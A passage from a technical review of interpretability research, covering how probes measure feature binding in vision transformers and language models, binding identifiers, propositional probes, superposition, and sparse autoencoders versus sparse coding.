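| Attention, all patch tokens | 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 (94.1%) | 29.8 |

The linear probe recovers almost no information from the summary token beyond the features themselves, while the quadratic probe recovers nearly as much as the deep probe. Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information, mostly in quadratic form.

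The attention probe in the last row takes all the patch tokens as input. For each object, it learns a query vector that weights the patches, then applies a quadratic probe to their weighted average. When the object is present, the patch with the highest weight almost always lies on it. So the network's patch tokens keep nearly all of the binding information, but partly by representing objects in separate tokens. Once the probe has selected the patch with the red square, it only has to detect "red" and "square" in one vector, which is an AND. The result gives little evidence about how a single vector could bind the features of several objects.

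### Sharing weights across objects

The 64 quadratic probes each have their own matrix W, so they could succeed even if the network used an unrelated pattern for every combination. To test for something more systematic, Huang and colleagues replaced the matrix for each object by a product of two parts:

W = Uᵀ_colour V_shape

All red objects share the same U and all squares share the same V, so the probes for "red square" and "red circle" have to detect "red" in the same way. If the code is factored, meaning that each colour and each shape contributes in the same way to every combination, this restriction should raise the loss only slightly. If the network has memorised a separate pattern for each combination, 16 shared matrices can't fit all 64 patterns, and the loss should rise sharply.

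With a sixth of the parameters, the loss rose by 2.4 bits, from 22.0 to 24.4. Calculated by the published method, that leaves about 10 of the 12.5 bits. This is fairly good evidence that the information the probe reads is factored. In this experiment, every object could appear in training, and only the sets of objects were new. A stricter test would leave some combinations out of training and build their probes from the shared parts.

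### A difference of two estimates

One estimates I(O;Z|F) by subtracting an estimate of I(F;Z) from an estimate of I(O;Z). The difference between these two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. A poor feature probe underestimates I(F;Z), so the calculation counts some information about the features as information about binding. McAllester and Stratos (2018) make the general point in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a difference of two cross-entropy estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

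The linear probe's result depends heavily on which feature loss is used. Huang and colleagues used the quadratic probe's feature loss, 1.6 bits, in all three summary-token rows. This keeps the subtracted term constant, but it compares a linear probe for objects with a quadratic one for features. Using the linear probe's own feature loss, 4.4 bits, changes its result from 0.3 bits to 3.1. Neither result measures what the network encodes, and the "0.8%" is best quoted with its method.

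A true lower bound is available, because I(F;Z) can't exceed H(F):

I(O;Z|F) ≥ H(O) − loss − H(F)

This gives the last column of the table. The linear probe's 5.7 bits are fewer than the 7.0 bits that perfect knowledge of the features would provide, so its result is not evidence of binding. The quadratic and deep probes lose only about 1.5 bits each, so their results are still evidence of binding.

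The calculation also needs the true entropies, which Huang and colleagues know for the images they generated. McAllester and Stratos prove that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee more than about 2 ln N + 5 nats of mutual information from N samples, which is about 34 bits for 9,800 samples. For photographs, Huang and colleagues had to estimate the entropy by assuming that objects occur independently, so their figures of 40% to 47% depend on that assumption.

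### Counts can look like binding

A more serious problem is that the feature code records whether a colour is present, but not how many objects have it. An activation that encodes "five red objects, two blue objects, four squares" contains a lot of information beyond F without linking any colour to any shape. If five of the six possible red objects are present, one of them is probably a red square.

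One can estimate how much the counts are worth. If we ignore the rule that every colour and shape must appear, there are C(36,18) possible scenes, or 33.1 bits. Once we know that a colour has r objects, there are C(6,r) ways to choose their shapes. The colour counts therefore carry

log₂ C(36,18) − 6 · E[log₂ C(6,r)] ≈ 33.1 − 22.6 = 10.5 bits

and the shape counts carry the same. The two overlap little, so together they could supply roughly 20 of the 32.9 bits. The deep probe's 13.9 bits are below that level, so the summary token might contain no binding at all. The attention probe's lower bound of 29.8 bits is well above it, so the patch tokens must contain more than counts.

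Weight sharing does not rule out the use of counts either. If colours and shapes are paired at random, the expected number of red squares is the number of red objects times the number of squares, divided by 18. The shared matrices can compute this kind of product if both counts are linearly recoverable.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tests whether a probe can name the colour and shape of one small target in an image. The target is a circle or upright triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects. In altered versions of the images, the target swaps its colour, its shape or both with other objects. These swaps change the correct answer but keep the positions and the number of objects of each colour and each shape the same.

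In SigLIP, an image–text network similar to CLIP, a probe with one hidden layer reading the summary vector got both the original and the altered image right in 3.2% of cases, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A linear probe did no better. Yet on unaltered images with 10 to 19 other objects, the same nonlinear probe was right 62% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It seems to have relied on counts, since its accuracy rose when more objects shared the target's shape and fell when more had the rival shape. An attention probe on the patch tokens got both the original and the altered image right in 93.5% of cases.

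This shows that a probe can score far above chance on a binding task without detecting binding. It doesn't prove that the 13.9 bits in DINOv2 are counts, because the network is different and the target covered only a few of SigLIP's 729 patches, so a swap may have changed the summary vector too little for a probe to detect. Applying the same kind of swap to Huang and colleagues' images would be a much better test than the feature code alone.

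There is also evidence for binding in summary vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues found that linear probes on CLIP reached 96% accuracy. Counts can't explain this result, because swapping the colours of two objects leaves all counts unchanged. But the probes' accuracy fell to around 60% in pictures with many objects.

They also trained linear probes to detect one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and these were over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. A probe could do this without binding by comparing the number of red objects with the number of cubes, which are equal unless the red sphere is present. The counts would need to be quite precise, so some binding may be involved, but the two-object result is stronger evidence of it.

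### What a more powerful probe can and cannot add

The information is in the vector even if the quadratic probe, which has 64 times as many parameters as the linear one, learned the task by itself. The test scenes were new, and the probe's loss was almost the same in training (21.4 bits) as in testing (22.0).

The objection matters more for claims about the form of the code. As with the two-slot additive code, the probe may be doing the multiplication that links colour to shape. The gap between the linear and quadratic probes suggests that reading the objects from the vector requires products, but it doesn't show that the network computes them.

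Part of the gap may come from how well each probe models the dependencies between objects, rather than from the activation. For instance, once objects of six different colours have appeared, the other two colours are impossible. Counting distinct colours is not a linear operation on the earlier answers, so the linear probe is at a disadvantage even before it uses the activation. The earlier answers matter a great deal, since the quadratic probe's loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits without them.

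There are also several families of quadratic probe. A full matrix of products would need about a thousand times as many parameters as the linear probe, so the factor of 64 implies a low-rank matrix. The formula xᵀWx also has no linear term. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a family of probes should stay the same under any affine change of the activations' coordinates, such as a rotation or a shift. A shift adds a linear term to xᵀWx, so a quadratic probe needs its own linear term to meet this standard.

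Even a sound measurement of binding information doesn't show that the network uses it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP may be an example, since it fails to match images with the right captions even though both vectors contain information about which features belong together.

### Control tasks

Researchers had already studied probe capacity in work on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. They also built a control task that gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

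| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer helped restrain the probe, as did stronger weight decay and, for parts of speech, less training data. Dropout, then the most popular method, mostly did not help.

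However, the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on such a control task, although other tests had suggested it was the most selective of those compared. The paper suggests that the representation itself may help with the random task, for example by making words easy to identify.

A probe for binding could succeed by reading the features and ignoring how they are paired. Shuffling the object codes among images with the same feature code would control for this, because it keeps everything the features predict about the object codes and destroys the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels only among reasoning steps at the same position, so that position alone can't explain a probe's success. To control for counts as well, swapped pairs are more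 practical than shuffling, because very few images would have exactly the same counts.

Recent papers usually combine several checks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives its control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones, and repeats the main analysis with a nonlinear probe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) adds a description-length measure, which counts the bits needed to send the labels while the probe learns from those already sent. A probe that needs many examples gets a worse score even if it ends up accurate. It is still essential to test probes on new examples. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 72% of the nonlinear probes that fit their training data failed on the test data.

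### Giving the probe the features

Conditional probing avoids much of the trouble with subtraction. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (*Conditional probing*, 2021) train one probe on a baseline together with the activation, and another on the baseline with the activation replaced by zeros. The difference between the two probes' losses estimates what the activation adds. Using word identity as the baseline, they found that part-of-speech information lasted into deeper layers of two language models than earlier comparisons had suggested.

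To measure binding, the baseline would be the feature code and the earlier answers in the list. The probe's loss would then be an upper bound on H(O|Z,F). In the 18-object dataset H(O|F) is known to be 32.9 bits, so 32.9 − loss is a lower bound on I(O;Z|F), and there is no need to subtract the result of a separate feature probe. The run with zeros would also show how well each probe family models the dependence among the objects, which would make the comparison of linear and quadratic probes fairer. If the baseline also included the colour and shape counts, about 12 bits of uncertainty would remain, and any reduction in those 12 bits would have to come from binding.

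## Measuring relations between two tokens

A transformer computes a separate vector for each token, so it doesn't have to fit a whole scene or text into one. It can store an object's colour in one token's vector and its shape in another's, and link them by giving both vectors something in common. A probe that reads one token at a time can miss this relation, however powerful it is. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found, for instance, that the final token of Llama-3.1-70B does not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes that a text describes. To test for relations between two tokens, a probe needs both vectors as input, which changes what a comparison of linear and quadratic probes can show.

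### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) asked this question about vision transformers in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They took pairs of patches from photographs and trained several probes to predict whether both patches lie on the same object. Here x and y are the two patches' vectors at some layer:

| Probe | Score |
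|---|---|
| Linear | w·x + w·y + b |
| Diagonal quadratic | w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + … + b |
| Full quadratic | xᵀWy + b, with W symmetric |
| Pointwise | p·q, where p = softmax(Cx + c) and q = softmax(Cy + c) |

The pointwise probe labels each patch separately, then compares the labels. Li and colleagues trained one version to name the object's class, such as "car", and another to tell individual objects apart.

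Since 72.6% of the pairs lie on different objects, a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The full quadratic probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained with image labels, 82.9% on CLIP, and only 76.3% on MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. A single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings scored 77.2%. This simpler method is a better baseline than always answering "different", and the quadratic probe on DINOv2-Large beat it by 13 percentage points.

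### Why the linear probe had to fail

The full quadratic probe did better than the others from the middle layers on. Li and colleagues take its lead over the linear probe as evidence that the network represents "same object" in quadratic form. But the linear probe would do badly on this question even if each patch stored its object in the simplest possible way.

Write g(x) for w·x. Take two patches x₁ and x₂ on one object, and two patches y₁ and y₂ on another. To get both same-object pairs right, the probe needs

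- g(x₁) + g(x₂) + b > 0
- g(y₁) + g(y₂) + b > 0

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

[g(x₁) + g(y₁) + b] + [g(x₂) + g(y₂) + b] > 0

At least one bracket must be positive, so the probe also classifies at least one pair of patches from different objects as "same". The argument doesn't depend on g being linear, so replacing w with a deep network wouldn't help as long as the probe only adds up one number from each patch.

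Suppose that each patch has a 1 in the coordinate for its own object and 0 in the others. A linear probe on one patch can read this linear encoding perfectly. The product x·y is 1 for two patches on the same object and 0 otherwise, so the quadratic probe is always right, while the linear pair probe still fails. The XOR problem arises again here because the analyst is testing whether two values are equal. The gap between the two probes is therefore weak evidence of how a patch stores its object.

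Li and colleagues' own data suggest that the code within a patch may be simple. They made an image with four copies of the same car and subtracted each patch's vector in the first car from the matching patch's vector in each of the other three. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, which flat boundaries could separate. However, each copy is also shifted by a fixed amount from the first, so a linear code for position would produce similar clusters.

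### Comparisons that bear on the representation

The pointwise probes are more informative, because they can express "same or different" if the patches contain suitable labels. The version trained to tell individual objects apart did worse than the full quadratic probe. This could mean that the network has no fixed set of directions for "object 1", "object 2" and so on that works in every image. But the gap could also come from training, because the quadratic probe learned from same-or-different labels while the pointwise one learned to outline objects. Li and colleagues also suggest that the pointwise probe's softmax discards useful detail. Training the pointwise probe on the same labels as the quadratic one would be a fairer test.

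The version trained on classes can't distinguish two cars, so the quadratic probe's higher score is evidence that it uses information more specific than class. Some of that information may be position, since nearby patches usually belong to the same object and a quadratic probe can compare positions as easily as identities. In one photograph of overlapping deer, the quadratic probe separated the animals and linked disconnected parts of the same deer, which proximity alone wouldn't explain. Accuracy on pairs of patches matched for distance would be stronger evidence than a single photograph.

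The network also seems to use position. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches look identical, only their position codes can make attention treat them differently. In the later layers of DINOv2-Large, a linear probe for position became less accurate, and the same-object probe began to classify two identical cars as one object. Testing only the last layer could therefore miss binding present in the middle layers.

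The networks were compared on the same question with the same type of probe, so the difference between 90.2% and 76.3% must come from their activations. One likely cause is training. Another is that DINOv2 processed each image whole, while CLIP, at least, received it as several separate crops. Patches in different crops can't exchange information, which may have lowered CLIP's score.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when they disturb the part of the activation that the probe reads. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they used the probe's matrix to extract a "binding" component from each patch and shuffled these components among the patches of an image. They then retrained simple linear outputs that divide the image into regions. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions:

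| | No shuffling | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions by class | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Regions by individual object | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Shuffling the component reduced the score for individual objects by about a fifth and the score for classes by about a ninth, as expected if the component helps to tell objects apart. It also raised DINO's own training loss, the result that comes closest to showing that the network uses the component. But shuffling any component of similar size might do comparable damage, and Li and colleagues describe no control with a random component.

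In a second experiment, they replaced each patch's component with the average over its true object, which raised the score for individual objects to 37.0%. This is weaker evidence because the replacement uses the correct outlines, which reveal part of the answer. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

### Binding identifiers in language models

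The clearest evidence for a relation stored across two tokens comes from language models. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for the city of one of them. They proposed that the model gives each pair an identifier and adds it to both members:

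- name in pair k: f(name) + b(k)
- country in pair k: f′(country) + b′(k)

The identifiers b(k) and b′(k) can be different vectors, but the model can still match them. To find Bob's country, it selects the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the identifiers should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first to estimate b′(1) − b′(0), counting pairs from zero. They added this vector to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy on the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Doing the same to the names had the same effect. When they swapped the identifiers of both names and countries, the changes cancelled out and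 accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

These vectors are averages, so the test avoids much of the false-positive risk of fitting a flexible map. The identifiers also work beyond the task they were estimated on. On the capitals task with three pairs, where chance is 33%, identifiers estimated on that task gave 88% accuracy, those estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71%, and random vectors gave 31%.

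The token "France" contains the country and an identifier for its pair. If people and countries are paired at random, neither part indicates whether Alice or Bob lives there, so even a perfect nonlinear probe on that token alone could only guess. A probe given both tokens can recover this information by comparing "France" with "Alice".

Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism in another model, Tulu-13B, on a multiple-choice task in which the texts matched options such as "Positive" to letters. Copying only the activations at the end of the option's text from one prompt to another changed the letter the model gave, even though the words at that point were the same. Those activations evidently contained both the option and its letter, so a probe on one of them could in principle read the pairing.

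### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) turned the idea into a method for reading whole statements, such as "Greg is a nurse", in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Linear probes first find the names, countries, occupations and foods in a text, one token at a time. A second step scores how strongly two tokens s and t are bound:

d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

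Here zₛ and zₜ are the tokens' activations, U projects them onto 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions, and S weights those dimensions. The method then assigns each country, occupation or food to the name with the highest score.

The formula is a quadratic probe on two tokens, like the one for image patches, but its matrix is obtained differently. Feng and colleagues removed the difference between the identifiers in texts with two pairs. They then added small vectors to the names and the attributes, and measured which combinations made the model answer correctly again. The 50 dimensions are those with the strongest joint effect. The matrix therefore reflects how the model compares tokens, so the probe's success is better evidence about the model than it would be if the matrix had been fitted to labelled pairs.

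They tested the method on Tulu-2-13B with texts about two people, each with three attributes. "Exact" means all six statements were right. "Overlap" is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the predicted and true lists combined.

| Text | Exact | Overlap | Exact, by asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% |
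| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% |

The proper baseline for binding is an overlap of 0.33, because someone who knew all six attributes but gave them all to the same person would get three statements right out of nine. Replacing the 50 dimensions with random ones gave exactly this overlap on the simple templates, while exact matches fell to zero. Much of the drop on harder texts comes from the single-token probes. If their errors were independent, exact matches could reach only about 68% on the stories and 35% on the Spanish versions, even with perfect binding.

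The method can also recover statements that the model's answers contradict. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the simple texts, the model's answers matched all six statements 7% of the time, while the probes matched all six 98% of the time.

Two people are an easy case. With three, the score d did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Swapping activations within the 50 dimensions did exchange their attributes, so those dimensions contained the relevant information, but the score was probably too noisy to detect it.

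### What happens with twenty pairs

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended this work to longer lists in *Mixing Mechanisms*, with up to twenty groups of entities in one text. They distinguish three ways in which a model could find what Tim loves in "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea":

- positional: Tim is in the fourth group, so take the drink or food from the fourth group
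- lexical: take it from the group that contains "Tim"
- reflexive: follow a pointer that leads directly to "tea"

The last one matters because a token in a transformer cannot attend to later tokens. If the question is "Who loves tea?" and the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text, the token "Tim" cannot contain any record of "tea", but the token "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim".

To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions. They ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They then copied the activation at the last token into the run on the first text, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. A positional signal encodes "second group" and leads to "jam". A lexical signal encodes "Ann" and leads to "ale", and a reflexive signal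 leads to "pie". If the copied activation has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

In Gemma-2-2B with twenty groups, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, as if the model represented the position only roughly. In the middle of the list, the lexical mechanism contributed more when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism contributed more when it was the first. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

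The copied activation contained a pointer to the answer, not the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing what Ann loves in the second text from "pie" to "cod", which does not occur in the first text. Copying the activation from the same layer no longer made the model give the second text's answer, because the first text contained nothing for the pointer to refer to. Copying the activation from one layer later, which did contain the answer, made the model output "cod".

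They then fitted a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The positional term is a bell curve centered on group i_P, with a width σ that depends on the position. Each bracket is 1 for the group its mechanism selects and 0 for the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's similarity to the model's output probabilities was 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a formula that always picks group i_P.

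The second figure exaggerates the difference, because the similarity measure heavily penalises a formula that puts all the probability on the wrong group. A formula that spreads the probability evenly over all groups scores 0.50. A formula with only the bell curve for position averages about 0.76, so adding the lexical and reflexive terms raises the score by roughly 0.19. Each probability is also an average over 150 interventions, which makes it easier to match than the answer to an individual question.

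These results can be reconciled with an earlier one. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position codes that attention uses, so that the two names appeared to have traded places, and the model's answers hardly changed. An identifier can record that a name was in the first pair, and this record stays in the activation even if the token later appears to be somewhere else. The "position" in the positional mechanism is probably this stored record.

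Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear probes to read a token's group number. The first and last groups were easy to separate, but the middle ones overlapped, and more so as the list grew. A test based on matching identifiers may therefore work with two or three pairs but fail with twenty, even though the model can still answer. If the model uses the lexical mechanism, a single-token probe may do better, since the token for "tea" can contain a copy of "Tim".

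### Why identifiers give a dictionary little to find

If identifiers are effectively random from one text to the next, as Wattenberg and Viégas think possible, an SAE has no recurring direction to learn. It may spread the identifier's part of the activation over many latents with no clear meaning, or leave it in the reconstruction error.

The identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found are at least partly consistent across texts. Their experiment averages over hundreds of texts, and the average would carry no signal if the first pair had a new identifier each time. In short texts of this kind, an SAE could well find latents for "belongs to the first pair" and "belongs to the second pair". But an analyst who sees the first latent active on both "Alice" and "France" may mistake it for a record of word order. No single latent represents "Alice lives in France", because the relation is represented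 by matching latents on the two tokens.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes temporal SAEs, which are trained to give adjacent tokens similar latents. Their training loss still measures how well they reconstruct each token's activation separately, so representing a relation between distant tokens does not lower the loss.

### Distances and differences between tokens

An older method looks for relations in the distance between two tokens. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, tests whether a language model represents the grammatical structure of a sentence. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. As Wattenberg and Viégas describe it, the probe learns one matrix M such that

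‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ distance between words i and j in the tree

and this works well in a middle layer of BERT, an early transformer for language.

A simple construction explains why the distance is squared. Each link in the tree gets its own direction of length one, perpendicular to all the others, and each word is the sum of the links between it and the root. When we subtract one word from another, the links they share cancel out and only those on the path between them remain, so the squared length of the difference is the number of links on that path. Each word's place in the tree is stored as a sum of directions, but computing the distance between two words takes a quadratic formula. As with the image patches, the products come from measuring a relation between the two.

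Wattenberg and Viégas also suggested training a dictionary on differences between tokens instead of on the tokens themselves. If adjectives differ from the nouns they modify by a consistent vector, an SAE might find a latent for "modifies". Nobody seems to have published results from such an experiment.

Taking the difference between two tokens would probably work less well for identifiers. Suppose both members of a pair carry the same identifier, b(1) for the first pair and b(2) for the second. The identifiers cancel to zero when the two tokens come from the same pair. When they come from different pairs, the identifiers leave b(1) − b(2) or b(2) − b(1), depending on the order. Zero lies halfway between these two vectors, so no flat boundary separates "same pair" from "different pair". An SAE could still learn one latent for each of the two vectors, but an analyst would then have to recognise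 a bound pair from the absence of both latents. With twenty pairs there would be 380 such vectors, one for each ordered choice of two different pairs.

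## Why a linear probe can fail on features that are encoded linearly

A linear probe can fail on a single feature, such as "red", even when the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Superposition causes this failure, which is easy to mistake for non-linear composition. In non-linear composition, the probe can fail because the label, such as "same object", is a relation that no weighted sum can express.

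### How a flat boundary bends

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, where two features share one dimension and h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0. ReLU(h) equals x₁ unless both features are active, so it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in x₁, or 99% when p is 1%. The best linear regression explains 50%, however small p is. A yes-or-no probe still does well, because the threshold h > 0.5 also fails only when both features are active.

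A threshold is not enough in an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which has three features in two dimensions. At most two features are active at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the probe has to tell whether x₁ is above ½. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (2, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair of features fills its own sector of the plane, so the activation determines all three strengths exactly. But no straight line separates "above ½" from "below ½". Take two activations for which the answer is "above":

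- x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 1 give h = (0.7, 0.87)
- x₁ = 0.6 and x₃ = 1 give h = (0.7, −0.87)

The point halfway between the two activations is (0.7, 0), which is also the activation for x₁ = 0.35 alone, so the correct answer there is "below". Any line with the two activations on one side has their midpoint on that side too, so no linear probe can classify all three points correctly. The boundary is the plane x₁ = ½ in the space of the three features, but in activation space it has a corner at (1, 0), with one arm parallel to v₂ and the other to v₃.

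The corner may not be apparent from the training data. If features 1 and 3 are never active together in training, a line through (1, 0) parallel to v₂ classifies every training example correctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive this line's accuracy on the held-out pair for general angles. With the angles above, the accuracy is 75%, because the probe misses half of the cases where x₁ is above ½.

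A more flexible method does not necessarily do better. In a similar toy setting, an SAE with a hidden layer of 256 units added to its encoder recovered the features of familiar pairs almost perfectly, but it mapped every example of the new pair onto one of the familiar pairs.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* says a feature is in "non-linear superposition" if only a non-linear decoder can recover it. The name may be confusing because the encoding is still linear.

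### How many dimensions each kind of decoder needs

Suppose a network stores m features in d dimensions, with at most k active at once. Two results describe how large d has to be:

- With a suitable non-linear decoder, d of order k log(m/k) is enough.
- With a linear decoder, d must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k), and order k² log m is enough.

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from a small number of measurements. Garg and colleagues proved the linear result, where the k² comes from interference between features. In the worst case, the unwanted terms from the other active features all have the same sign, so each must be below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Fitting m directions that overlap so little takes on the order of (k/ε)² log m dimensions.

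Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active at once. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. These figures were calculated with the formulas' unknown constants set to one, so they illustrate the scaling but don't predict how many dimensions a real model needs. In simulations with up to 200 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a constant of about 2 for non-linear recovery, which would double the 920.

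The linear figure is less certain. Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for errors ε above √5 · k^1.5/√m, which is 2.2 in this example. A probe that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1, so the theorem doesn't cover this example. The construction they use to show that k² log m dimensions are enough would need over two million here for ε = 0.5, which is more than one per feature.

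The theorem allows the best possible feature directions and probes, but requires every feature to be readable on every input with at most k active features. The lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features read with a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid it, so a latent with a ReLU encoder has the same worst-case limit as a linear probe.

A good probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but it need not be parallel to the direction of the feature it reads. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which every probe is accurate even though each is almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction. So researchers can't assume that a successful probe's weights give the feature's direction.

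### Typical inputs are easier than the worst case

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, drops the demand that linear readings work on every input. If the feature directions are random and the set of k active features is chosen independently of them, all m readings have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

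This grows with k instead of k². For m = 1,000,000 features with k = 100 active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, it gives about 15,300 dimensions. A researcher who tests one feature needs only one accurate reading, so m becomes 1 and the figure drops to about 4,200.

If directions were random, a linear probe for one feature in a 4,096-dimensional model would be almost perfect on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The interference would have a standard deviation of about √(k/d) = 0.16, so a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would be more than three standard deviations from either. In ordinary text, the probe could still be of little use. A feature that is active 100 times in a million occurs only once per 10,000 activations, and the probe would raise about seven false alarms in that many.

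Random interference can't explain a probe that performs far worse than this on a balanced test. The directions may not be random. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions. Vompa points out that this overlap helps a linear reading in familiar cases, but that a model may also have to represent "Christmas in July". He calls the connection between his theorem and real language models speculative.

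### Sparse inference, one activation at a time

Someone who knows the feature directions can do better than a linear reading by looking for a sparse explanation of each activation. With the directions as the columns of a dictionary D, this means finding the z that minimises

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, does this in a loop:

1. Start with every entry of z at zero.
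2. Compute the residual h − Dz, the part of the activation that z does not yet explain.
3. Take the inner product of the residual with every dictionary direction, and add a small multiple of the results to z.
4. Move every entry of z towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero.
5. Push z a little further in the direction of its latest change, which speeds up convergence, and return to step 2.

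This typically takes 100 to 300 rounds. The first round is a linear reading followed by a threshold, so features still interfere with each other. Once a feature has an entry in z, step 2 subtracts its contribution from the activation, so overlapping directions respond to it less. An entry that became active by mistake can return to zero. The loop uses no training data beyond what went into the dictionary, so it works the same way on new combinations of features.

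An SAE's encoder replaces the loop with a single learned step. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that closing the gap completely requires an encoder flexible enough to compute the best sparse code for every activation, and training that gets it to do so.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the standard SAE encoder cannot recover every combination of up to k features. This is because the latents' values before the ReLU lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however many latents there are. An SAE could still be accurate on a narrower set of inputs.

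### Testing on new combinations

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) left open how sparse coding would perform on inputs unlike the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations made by adding random feature directions, so the encoding was linear. They used between 50 and 10,000 features, with 10 active at a time, and again asked whether x₁ was above ½.

In training, feature 1 was active only alongside features from one half of the list, and in testing only alongside features from the other half. Every feature occurred in training, so only the combinations were new. Guessing would be right half the time. For all methods except the linear probe, a simple classifier predicted the answer from the recovered features.

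| Method | Dictionary | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, "oracle" | true directions | about 97% at every size |
| FISTA with dictionary learning | learned | 92% with up to 500 features, worse than the linear probe at larger sizes |
| Linear probe | none | 83% with up to 500 features |
| SAEs | learned | no consistent advantage over the linear probe |

The dictionary-learning method alternates between running FISTA and updating the directions. In a harder setting, with 100 features in 47 dimensions, it reached 88%, while the linear probe reached 68%. The SAEs did worse than the linear probe in that setting, with either 100 or 100,000 training examples.

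The oracle's score shows that the activations contained the answer even for new combinations. Feature 1's direction was always the same, but a researcher who saw only the linear probe's 68% might have concluded that the network represents the feature differently depending on which other features are present.

A good score on one label can also be a poor guide to how well linear readings recover the other features. With 10,000 features, linear readings still ranked cases with x₁ above ½ ahead of other cases about 93% of the time, even though the average correlation between linear readings and the true features had fallen to 0.07.

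### The learned dictionary is the main problem

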